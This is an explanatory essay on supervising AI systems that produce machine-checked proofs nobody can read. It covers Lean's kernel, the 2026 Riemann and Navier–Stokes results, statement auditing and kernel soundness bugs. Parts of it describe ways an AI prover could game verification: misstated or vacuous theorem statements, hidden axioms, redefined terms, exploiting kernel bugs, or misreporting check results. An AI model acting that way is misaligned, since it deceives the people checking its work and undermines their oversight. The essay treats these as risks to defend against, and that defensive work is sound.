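# Can humans supervise AI that produces proofs they cannot follow? Explanation as a means of checking machine-made mathematics

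## How mathematicians check proofs, and what changed when machines began to write them

A mathematical proof is an argument that a statement must be true, given some starting assumptions. For most of the history of mathematics, people wrote proofs for other people to read, and mathematicians accepted a theorem once enough competent readers had checked the argument and found no gap. In 2026, AI systems began to produce proofs of major theorems that nobody has read through. A computer program checks each step of such a proof, and mathematicians accept the theorem on the basis of that check.

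Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems under human control, have long worried about the more general problem of supervising a system that does a job better than its supervisor can. Mathematics is a convenient place to study this problem. In medicine or economic policy, someone who cannot follow an AI system's reasoning usually cannot tell whether its answer is right either. In mathematics, a machine can confirm that an answer is right even when nobody understands why, so researchers can ask how much it helps a supervisor to know that an answer is right, and how much it helps to know why.

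### What a proof is for

One very small theorem is that the sum of two even numbers is even. An even number is a whole number added to itself, so the two numbers can be written as m + m and k + k. Their sum, m + m + k + k, rearranges to (m + k) + (m + k), which is also a whole number added to itself.

A reader who follows this proof is certain that no pair of even numbers, however large, is an exception, which testing a million pairs would not have established. The reader also gains some understanding of why, because the proof shows that each half of the sum is made of half of each original number. Anyone who understands this can show in a few seconds that the sum of two multiples of three is a multiple of three.

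Mathematicians seldom had reason to treat certainty and understanding as separate, because reading a proof supplied both. This picture is slightly idealised. Referees skim and lean on an author's reputation, and a reader can verify every line of a proof without seeing how the whole argument works. Mathematicians also cite theorems whose proofs they have never read. But ordinarily somebody had read the proof, and anyone with doubts could read it too.

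### Formal proof, Lean and the kernel

A formal proof is a proof in a programming language in which every step follows by fixed logical rules, so that a computer can check it. Most recent AI-generated formal proofs use a language called Lean. Leonardo de Moura developed its first version in 2013 at Microsoft as a tool for proving computer code correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity, in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). The theorem about even numbers looks like this in Lean:

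```
theorem even_plus_even (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + k, by omega⟩
```

Everything before `:=` on the second line is the formal statement, which is the theorem written in the proof language: if whole numbers a and b are even, then a + b is even. The rest is the proof. The two `obtain` lines name the halves of a and b. The last line gives m + k as half of the sum and leaves the remaining arithmetic to `omega`, a ready-made routine that solves simple equations of this kind.

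Lean expands those few lines into a much longer chain of elementary steps and passes the chain to its kernel, a small program that accepts or rejects each step. If a bug in `omega` produced an invalid step, the kernel would reject it and the proof would fail. The kernel applies the same rules to a proof that an AI system writes in Lean, even if nobody can reconstruct how the system found it. Trust in the proof therefore depends on the kernel and not on the system.

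The kernel cannot check whether the definitions behind the statement are right, though. The word `Even` means nothing to Lean until somebody defines it. If a careless author defined it so that every number counted as even, the kernel would accept a proof of that theorem too, and the top lines would look the same as they do above. This is one reason for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems, where human reviewers check each addition before it enters. Mathlib defines an even number as one equal to r + r for some r, and a person can look that up. Far harder notions have gone through the same process. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), Loeffler and Stoll describe how they built the theory of the Riemann zeta function into Mathlib, along with a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, more than a year before anybody had a proof of it. The library also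 saves later work, since researchers can reuse each definition and intermediate result indefinitely, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) points out.

Formal proofs can be much longer than the human originals, and specialists call the ratio of the two lengths the de Bruijn factor. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres, is a well-known case. After years of work, his referees would say only that they were 99 per cent certain of the proof, so Hales set out to have a computer check all of it, using proof software older than Lean. *Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025) reports that a few hundred printed pages became roughly half a million lines of code and then hundreds of millions of elementary steps in the kernel. Projects on that scale took teams of people years to complete, and most mathematicians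 did not write formal proofs.

AI systems removed that burden. In autoformalisation, an AI system translates ordinary mathematical writing into a formal language. By the late summer of 2026, this had become almost routine. Computational Complexity remarked in September that Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, had just formalised the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and had "hardly caused a stir".

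A formal proof can therefore serve as a certificate, which is evidence that a statement is true whether or not anyone understands the proof. An explanation is an account in words and ordinary mathematics, meant to let a person see why the result holds. The short proof about even numbers was both a certificate and an explanation.

### Proofs that nobody could read whole

Certificates without full explanations had begun to appear fifty years earlier. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They listed small patches of map, at least one of which must appear in any smallest counterexample. A computer then showed, patch by patch, that any counterexample containing the patch could be made smaller, so a smallest counterexample cannot exist. Yu and Jia count 1,936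 patches, while other accounts give 1,834. A person can read the argument that connects the list to the theorem, but nobody could work through the computer's part by hand.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed what kind of knowledge mathematics is. He held that a traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can look it over from beginning to end and confirm each step. Nobody had surveyed the four-colour proof in this way, so accepting it also depended on the premise that carefully written computer programs reliably give true results. People learn whether that premise is true from experience, as they learn whether a thermometer is accurate. Tymoczko accepted that the theorem was known, but he concluded that it was known in the way experimental results are known, and that mathematics now had an empirical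 part.

Tyler Burge, another philosopher, gave the best-known reply in 1998. A mathematician halfway through a long proof relies on remembering that an earlier step worked. Nobody calls this an experiment on the mathematician's brain or demands a memory test first. Burge argued that the mathematician is entitled to rely on memory until there is some reason to doubt it. He thought the same was true of Appel and Haken's program, because it carried out their own reasoning, only faster, and they could say at any moment what it was doing and why.

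This reply seems right about Appel and Haken, and the distinction it draws matters more now than it did in 1998. It supports relying on a kernel, a program that people wrote and understand, even to check a proof produced by a neural network, but it doesn't support accepting a theorem on the network's output alone, since nobody can say how the network reaches its answer. Neither philosopher could offer a way to recover the lost understanding. Georges Gonthier's fully formal proof of the four-colour theorem, completed in 2005, ended reasonable worries about bugs but did not explain the theorem any better.

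People can produce unreadable proofs without computers. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, which are roughly like prime numbers in arithmetic. Its proof takes up more than ten thousand pages across several hundred journal articles. People wrote all of those pages and other people read them, but probably no one person has read them all. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, yet one large case had no published proof until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith supplied it in 2004, in 1,221 pages. In between, mathematicians who used the classification were trusting a community's sense of what its members had finished. Still, Yu and Jia note that even enormous proofs of this older kind usually have a hierarchy of key ideas that a specialist can summarise.

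Even that much is hard to find in the Boolean Pythagorean triples proof of 2016. The problem asks whether one can colour every whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all get the same colour. The answer is no, because the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured this way but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. To show this, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek had to rule out all 2⁷⁸²⁵ possible colourings, a number with more than 2,300 digits. They cut the problem into pieces and gave them to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a set of yes-or-no conditions can all hold together. The resulting certificate took up about 200 terabytes, and Yu and Jia report that checking it still takes about two days on a modern computing cluster. Anyone who reruns the check can be sure that no suitable colouring exists once 7,825 is included,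 but nobody knows why the limit falls there and not at some other number.

These proofs stayed at the margins of mathematics. In each, people had deliberately divided the problem into many separate cases for a computer to work through, and most mathematics is not done that way. A mathematician in 2020 could reasonably treat unreadable proofs as a curiosity.

### The results of 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude, prompted by an employee with no mathematical training, had greatly improved a classical partial result on the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. Much of what mathematicians want to know about prime numbers depends on it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) records that the share of zeros known to lie on the line rose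 from about 42 per cent to more than 66 per cent. Human mathematicians read and condensed the argument before it went into Lean, so human reading was still part of the checking.

On 8 September OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids such as water and air. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for each of seven problems, one of which was whether solutions to these equations can break down, with some quantity becoming infinite in finite time. Quanta Magazine reported in *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents, copies of a model working with little supervision, proved that a breakdown can happen. The proof covers the versions of the problem in which a smooth outside force drives the fluid. The agents took 88 hours. A different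 model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 more to produce and check the Lean version, according to an OpenAI passage quoted by Willison in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). OpenAI also released a written proof of 166 pages, which a specialist can read, but the Lean check was finished long before anyone had done so.

The next release was hard to read because of its size. OpenAI announced on 21 September, in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that the same model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, and on 6 October it put a far larger collection online. Reports of the collection's size disagree because they count different things. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) gives the number of papers, which OpenAI had sorted into 372 groups of results. The other common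 figure, 377, is the number of results, which Torres (2026) takes from Quanta Magazine in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The 372 and the 377 probably describe nearly the same thing, about one result for every two papers, though the reason for the difference of five is unclear. By 16 October the number of papers had fallen to 719 after three withdrawals, which EconoTimes noted in *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026).

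OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so if each group answers roughly one of them, it succeeded on about one in eleven. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI estimated in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The company supplied Lean versions of many of the proofs and promised more. A specialist could read any one of these papers in the usual way, but more than 700 appeared on one day, and somebody has to read those without a Lean version. When OpenAI released three further results on 26 October, it described such manuscripts as "raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* and asked outside experts to organise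 groups that would try to understand them.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and of a well-known generalisation of it, which he had found with Claude over months of guided work. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) counted about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. No paper came with the proof; Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. One reader covering twenty pages of dense mathematics every day would need about 34 years. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after a series of independent checks. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted two new Lean versions proving the same theorems. One has about 76,000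 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, and the other has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be easier to read.

Also on 20 November, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same generalised hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had written it without AI, and another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. Torres reports that within about eight hours several people had written to Vakil about problems that AI models had helped them find. Expert reading had always been slow and fallible, and it was now slower than checking with AI, even for proofs written by humans.

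### What a supervisor can go on

Oversight here means people supervising a system that may be more able than they are. Researchers often describe it in terms of a prover, which produces a claim and its support, and a verifier, usually the weaker party, which decides whether to accept the claim. The capability gap is how much more able the prover is than the verifier. Traditionally, the gap between an author and a referee was small, and the referee dealt with it by reading the proof. Verifiers cannot read the Riemann proof, and they can read only a sample of the October papers.

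The shortage of readers extends beyond pure mathematics, to fields where much of what AI produces cannot be checked by a kernel. Gusev and Bernal Neira set groups of commercially available AI agents to work on optimisation theory and several physical sciences, and within weeks had more output than they could review. They thought a full review would take months. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, in which 46 per cent of those who save time by using AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

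There are five main views on what a human supervisor can base a judgement on if checking a proof no longer brings understanding. Some people hold that a machine-checked certificate is enough, and that people need only read the formal statement and confirm that it says what they meant. Others, who often cite the mathematician William Thurston on the place of understanding in mathematics, regard a proof that nobody can explain as incomplete, however many programs have accepted it. A third group would train AI systems to explain themselves to weaker checkers, so that right answers become easier to tell from wrong ones. A fourth group thinks people should check by working with the system, questioning it, picking test cases and rebuilding parts of the argument, much as some mathematicians are now doing with the Riemann proof. A fifth group warns that an explanation nobody can test gives false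 assurance, because a fluent explanation can be just as persuasive when the result is wrong. The same person can hold more than one of these views, for example by accepting certificates as sufficient in mathematics but wanting trained explanations everywhere else.

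## First view: a machine-checked certificate is enough, and people need only read the statement

When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Riemann proof, they wrote that they had full confidence in it. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that nobody had read the proof's 17 million lines, and that the only text that came with them was a four-page note. The communities looked forward to work that would explain the proof's new ideas, but they did not need an explanation to decide that the theorem was true.

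### Why a supervisor might not need an explanation

*Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) argues that formal methods make oversight possible by reducing what people have to check. Miranda's colleagues at Stanford had worried that AI models write faster than anyone can read, so people skim the output, trust it and end up confident about things they do not understand. Miranda thinks this worry treats checking as one person reading an endless stream of text, whereas in mathematics it divides into checking the proof and checking the statement. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to hundreds of pages, but the statement fits on one line. If Lean's kernel checks the proof, a person only has to confirm that the line of Lean correctly states the theorem.

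The argument depends on the kernel checking every step of a proof equally strictly, however long the proof is. Suppose one step of a long proof applies a theorem about prime numbers to 91. A tired referee might let this pass, since 91 looks prime. The kernel rejects the step unless it comes with a proof that 91 is prime, and no such proof exists, because 91 is 7 times 13.

A long proof gives a human reader more chances to overlook something, but the kernel's reliability does not fall with length in this way. People can therefore check one fairly small program instead of checking an enormous proof themselves. Experts can study that program for years, others can write their own versions and compare the results, and any confidence they gain applies to every proof the program checks. De Moura, who created Lean, tells audiences that they need to trust only the small kernel, not him or his automation.

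Thomas Hales has particular reason to value reliability, because the referees of his proof of the Kepler conjecture could get no further than 99 per cent certainty. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) says he values mathematics for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability" as a support for science and civilisation. An engineer who relies on a theorem needs it to be true, and can usually get by without knowing why it is. Formal proof used to take too much work to offer this reliability widely. Hales estimates that formalising his own proof took about 20 years of human work, while Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days.

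Human reading is also a weaker standard than its reputation suggests. In October 2026 the company Axiom released a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which specialists had been citing as a theorem for decades. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), AI agents directed by the company's staff wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. They had to resolve 34 noteworthy problems in the published proof, besides many misprints and missing conditions. The theorem was still proved, but some of the published arguments did not work as written.

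For AI oversight, though, the most important advantage of a certificate is that the supervisor does not have to trust the prover. *Validating a Lean Proof*, part of the official Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or try to mislead the user. It classes all unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious and sets out checks strong enough for that case, so a person can accept a theorem from a system while assuming that it is trying to cheat. Very little other work can be accepted on that assumption, and an explanation written by the same system would itself need checking.

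A public Lean leaderboard for AI systems that formalise mathematics already works this way. A solution counts if it is correct and passes the required tests, and readable code earns no extra credit.

### Buzzard's four questions

"Checked in Lean" can mean several things, and some of them are worth little. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who has promoted Lean for years, tried to sort them out in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog that appeared eight days before the Riemann proof. He recommends asking four questions about any Lean proof, particularly one from an AI system:

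1. Does the Lean statement match the theorem as mathematicians would write it?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it depend on a bug in the kernel?

To show how a statement can go wrong, Buzzard uses Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no three positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is 3 or more. His faulty version amounts to this:

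```
def FermatMisstated : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

In words, for all natural numbers x, y, z and n, if n is at least 3 then xⁿ + yⁿ is different from zⁿ. This looks right. But the symbol ℕ stands for Lean's natural numbers, which begin at 0. If x, y and z are all 0 and n is 3, both sides equal 0, so the statement is false. Lean accepts the definition anyway, because a false statement is still a well-formed statement. The repair is to say that the three numbers are positive:

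```
def FermatRepaired : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, x > 0 → y > 0 → z > 0 → n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

This slip is harmless in one respect, because the faulty statement is false and no proof of it can get past a working kernel. A team that kept failing would eventually look at the statement again. Slips that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. If somebody typed n > 3 where the theorem needs n ≥ 3, the statement would still be true and provable, but it would leave out cubes. If the conditions contradicted one another, say by requiring n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no cases would be left to prove and a one-line proof would be accepted. If a system also writes the statements, training that rewards it for getting proofs accepted could push it towards statements like these. Miranda concedes that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof. Naskrecki,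 in *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, warns students that a green check mark can certify the wrong theorem.

Buzzard's question about compiling is not trivial for the largest proofs. Compiling means running Lean over all the code to turn it into elementary steps, and a supervisor who has not done this, or heard from somebody who has, is taking the author's word. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had put the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because a Lean file is also a program and could in principle delete everything on the machine.

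Code that compiles may still prove something other than what it seems to. An author can redefine a familiar word in an earlier file, or finish a difficult proof by declaring the hard part an axiom, which is a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. Adding an axiom can be reasonable, for example when an old result would take too long to formalise, but Rute (2025) told the Lean community that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

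The recommended defence is a program called Comparator. A person writes a challenge file, which contains the statements with the proofs left blank and uses only definitions from Mathlib. Comparator then confirms that the submitted code proves exactly those statements and uses only permitted axioms, and passes the proof to one or more kernels. A supervisor who uses it properly can read the challenge file and ignore the submission. This is as close as anyone has come to Miranda's division of labour. However, Comparator checks only the formal theorem, not any written proof published beside it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) stress this limit in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*.

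When Buzzard wrote in November, nobody had systematically asked all four questions about OpenAI's October papers. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. Buzzard had no reason to expect the remaining tests to fail, but many people were treating the results as checked when they had been only partly checked.

### The checks on the Riemann proof

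The Riemann proof got much more attention. Its statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. It says that if the zeta function equals zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is one half. The negative even numbers are the "trivial" zeros, which Riemann's hypothesis leaves aside. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function is infinite there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib has to assign one. A number theorist can go through this in a few minutes. Other people had also fixed the wording before the proof existed, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to suit the argument.

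Andrew Sutherland of MIT began checking on the day of the release and posted his results as they came in. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) records that all 175,187 files compiled without error. The copies of Mathlib's files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, which rules out a doctored library. Within a day, dozens of other people had compiled the code and obtained the same raw proof.

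Sutherland also listed the axioms that the headline results depend on. They are only the three standard ones that most of Mathlib uses, so the hard part was not assumed as an extra axiom. Under the first, two statements that imply each other count as equal. The second allows a proof to pick a member from any collection that has at least one. The third guarantees that when a proof groups equivalent objects together, equivalent objects land in the same group.

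Members of the Lean community wrote a challenge file that uses only Mathlib, to check whether the code proved Mathlib's statement rather than a similar one. Comparator and a separate tool with its own comparison code each checked the proof against this file. Both comparisons showed that the theorem in Alpöge's files was the one in Mathlib. The same comparison covered four other theorems, including the generalised hypothesis.

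For the last of Buzzard's questions, the checkers worked on an export of the proof, a list of elementary steps that takes up about 62 gigabytes. The export contains nothing that a computer can run, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered. These are the main programs that accepted the proof:

| Checker | Origin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | Lean's developers, in C++ | Accepted every file, and later the full export |
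| nanoda | Chris Bailey, in Rust | Accepted the export in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads |
| lean4lean | Mario Carneiro, in Lean | Accepted every file, after a higher time limit for five of them |
| con-leche | Claude, under Joachim Breitner's supervision, in Lean | Accepted the export in just over three minutes on 64 threads |
| con-ron | An AI translation of con-leche into Rust | Accepted the export |

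The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean gave no verdict because they did not support one kind of definition that the proof uses, so the checking had to wait for newer versions. On the evening of 20 November, the official kernel was still processing the export, and Comparator had not finished its full run. The communities reported the next day that both had finished. Rubinstein separately compiled the files, listed the axioms and ran two of the kernels at the University of Waterloo, also without errors. Five days later, all six kernels that he tried accepted the much shorter version of the proof.

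AI was involved in both producing and checking this proof. Claude helped find it and wrote one of the checkers, and both Sutherland and Rubinstein used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run their tests. An AI system that would deceive its supervisors might also misreport the results, but nobody has to rely on the reports. Sutherland published the export, the logs and a digital fingerprint of every file, and anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the test with a few commands. The checkers Nanoda and lean4lean also existed before this proof did. With so many people obtaining the same result, the danger here is very small, but a supervisor who adopts this procedure for routine use should insist on at least one run that no AI system has set up.

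### Bugs in the kernel

All this depends on the kernels being correct. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Nobody has found a starting number that fails to do so. Lean accepted Kumar's proof, and so did a slightly old version of nanoda.

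It exploited a soundness bug, a fault that allows a kernel to accept a proof of something false. Even one such bug is serious, because every statement follows from a contradiction, so anyone who can prove one falsehood can prove anything. The official kernel skipped a necessary check when processing an unusual kind of definition. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, reports that Lean's developers had a fix ready one hour after they received a reduced example. Nanoda did make the check, but it had an unrelated bug, which its maintainers had corrected a week earlier, and the false proof happened to get past both checkers. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

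That month, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) announced the repair of another such bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of an OpenAI model. The bug did not affect people who used Comparator as recommended.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, thinks Lean's design is partly to blame. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he objects that Lean puts far too much into the kernel, the part that everyone has to trust. He also doubts the value of storing complete proofs so that a second program can recheck them. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that the main kernel had accepted, and in the Collatz episode the second program failed too. He does not claim that Isabelle is immune, since people have found soundness bugs in it as well.

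The record of independent checkers is a little better than this suggests. After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched Lean's kernel with an AI system that specialises in computer security and found several more bugs. Nanoda caught all of them. People found these bugs by deliberately searching for them, so Paulson may still be right that no second kernel has ever stopped a false proof in ordinary use. But the result does show that two separately written kernels usually fail in different places, which is the reason for having two. Lean4lean is less independent. It had the same fault as the official kernel in July because Carneiro had copied that part of the design, so its agreement with the official kernel is weaker evidence than nanoda's.

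Breitner, who works on Lean, thought that adding more checkers would not be enough. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026) explains that soundness bugs had been rare for years, but in 2026 AI models became very good at finding them, and people began to wonder whether an AI agent with a hard theorem to prove might look for a bug instead. He has not seen an agent do this unless somebody asked it to. That record is reassuring, but a bug may be far easier to find than a proof of a famous conjecture, and a supervisor would rather not depend on AI systems never noticing this.

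His solution was a checker with a mathematical proof that it never accepts a false theorem. His first attempt was too slow because the program had to produce a justification in set theory for each step as it checked. Con-leche has a single proof that covers the whole program, so the steps need no separate justification on each run. The proof uses a model, which interprets everything con-leche accepts as a statement about sets, so that every accepted theorem comes out true. A contradiction cannot come out true, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of one. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the program can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, with less computation than the official kernel needs.

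This proof assumes that set theory is free of contradictions. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system of this strength cannot establish its own consistency, so some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Logicians have shown that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when ordinary set theory is consistent together with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sets too large for the usual axioms to produce. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, showed that the two systems also prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. The Riemann hypothesis can be written as a statement of this type, so a mathematician who accepts set theory with these cardinals has no further reason to doubt Lean's logic on the Riemann hypothesis.

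Relying on con-leche is also somewhat circular, because the official kernel, the program under suspicion, checked the proof that con-leche is correct. I don't think this is a serious problem.

A false theorem could get through this way only if the official kernel had accepted a mistaken proof of con-leche's correctness, the mistake corresponded to a real flaw in con-leche, and that flaw let the theorem pass while nanoda and the other checkers also accepted it.

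De Moura is more concerned about the compiler, the program that turns con-leche's code into something a computer can run, because a bug there could make even a correct checker give wrong results. Con-ron therefore does the same job in Rust, which uses a different compiler. Breitner used another verification tool to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's method.

Size may become a bigger problem than bugs. One Lean project already exceeds 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of more than a billion. De Moura says the current way of running external kernels will not scale that far, and his team is working on methods that recheck only what has changed. Until those exist, an AI system could produce a proof that the official kernel accepts but that is too large for anyone to recheck in practice.

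### When the statement is too long to read

The kernel, then, is fairly reliable. The claim that people need only read the statement is harder to defend, because a statement can be short only when a library already defines its terms. The Riemann hypothesis takes two lines of Lean, but the challenge file for the five theorems draws on 51,692 definitions and supporting results, all in Mathlib. Nobody had to read these in November because Mathlib's reviewers had been reading them for years.

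When Mathlib lacks a definition, somebody has to write it, and today that is usually an AI system. Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups is only a few lines long, but it refers to definitions in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and its file imports more than 250,000 lines of code. By Buzzard's count, about 5,600 of those lines affect the theorem's meaning, including definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional groups that belong to none of the infinite families. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

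He thinks that by far the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. There is a good argument for this. The theorem says that every finite simple group appears on a certain list. If the definition meant for one sporadic group described some other object by mistake, the real group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no valid proof could exist. So a proof that passes the kernels is strong evidence that nothing is missing.

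The argument does not work for mistakes in the other direction. If one entry on the list had a definition so loose that it covered every finite group, a system could prove the theorem in a few lines. Axiom's proof took millions of lines, so a mistake that large is unlikely, but a smaller one could go unnoticed. For example, the proof would still be valid if the list included an extra entry that describes no simple group, unless the statement also required everything on the list to be simple.

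The Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems, is harder to check. A proposed Lean statement of it relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib, and there is no proof to serve as evidence that the definitions are right. A reviewer has to read the definitions or test them some other way.

One such way is to prove familiar facts about the defined objects. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) builds 15 of the 26 sporadic groups and proves how many elements each has and that each is simple. The smallest sporadic group, M₁₁, is the only simple group with 7,920 elements, so proving that a defined group is simple and has that many elements shows that it is M₁₁, however obscure the code. To apply this to Axiom's theorem, somebody would still have to prove the same facts about Tau Ceti's definitions, or prove that they describe the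 same groups as Höhn's. AI systems could do much of that work, and kernels could check it. A person would then read a short list of facts about each group and decide whether the list was enough to identify it.

This seems to be the best reply to the first view's critics, and it preserves most of what Miranda claims. Even 5,600 lines is about one for every 7,700 lines of Axiom's proof, so formalisation has greatly reduced the supervisor's task. But somebody still has to do the part that remains, and publishers sometimes release AI-generated Lean before that happens. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-formalised research, carries a notice that the kernel has checked the code but people still need to verify that the statements are faithful to the originals.

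### What the certificate leaves to people

Auditing a statement requires knowing what its terms should mean, which can take years of training. Miranda accepts this. The supervisor may ignore the proof but must understand the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, because skimming those is no safer than skimming the proof.

Somebody also has to decide whether the statement was the right one to prove. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem concerns fluids under a smooth external force. A kernel can check the Lean proof, but a mathematician or physicist has to judge whether the result settles what people wanted to know about fluids, or whether the interesting case was the one without an external force.

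Miranda would extend the method well beyond mathematics and suspects that most of what people care about, including love, could be formalized. Even if that is right, a formal theorem about the world needs premises about the world. A kernel can confirm that a bridge will carry a given load if its steel has a given strength, but an engineer has to find out whether the steel is that strong.

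## Second view: a proof that nobody can explain is incomplete

Three months before the Riemann proof appeared, the Fields medalist Terence Tao wrote in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) that a proof no person can properly explain "should be viewed as incomplete, even if it has been formally verified". He does not distrust kernels, and he agrees that a formally verified proof no longer depends on its author's reputation or care. But he says mathematicians wanted more from a proof than to know that a theorem is true.

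People who take this view often make two claims. The first is that mathematics exists to produce understanding, so a theorem without an explanation is unfinished. The second is that people cannot safely supervise an AI system whose proofs they do not understand. The arguments for the first claim are older and better developed, but someone could accept all of them and still think that a certificate is enough for a supervisor.

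### What Thurston thought mathematicians produce

The usual starting point is William Thurston's 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. Thurston, a geometer and another Fields Medallist, asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics. He thought it a mistake to begin by asking how they prove theorems, because that question assumes that progress consists of proving them. People new to computers, he observed, sometimes print out the first 10,000 primes, then find they have no use for the printout, because they wanted understanding rather than a list of answers. He explained the quarrel over the four-colour theorem in the same way. People wanted a proof they could understand, even though few seriously doubted the theorem.

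Thurston left the word "understanding" fairly loose. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided reasoning at Carnegie Mellon University, suggests treating it as a set of abilities, meaning the things a person can do with a piece of mathematics. Avigad's *Mathematical Understanding* (2026) includes a small theorem that shows the difference. The number 5 is 2² + 1², and 13 is 3² + 2². Their product, 65, is also a sum of two squares, 4² + 7². This always happens, and one proof is a line of school algebra:

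(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Anyone can multiply out both sides and see that they agree, but the line doesn't show how somebody thought of the right-hand side. Another proof uses complex numbers a + bi, where i² = −1. Multiplying a + bi by its mirror image a − bi gives a² + b², the norm of a + bi. The mirror image of a product is the product of the mirror images, so the norm of a product is the product of the norms. The product of two sums of two squares is therefore also a norm, and so a sum of two squares.

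Lean would accept either proof, and both make the theorem equally certain. But a reader of the second can derive the mysterious formula by multiplying a + bi by c + di, and can replace i with a square root of −2 to discover that numbers of the form a² + 2b² behave the same way. These are abilities in Avigad's sense, and a teacher could test for them.

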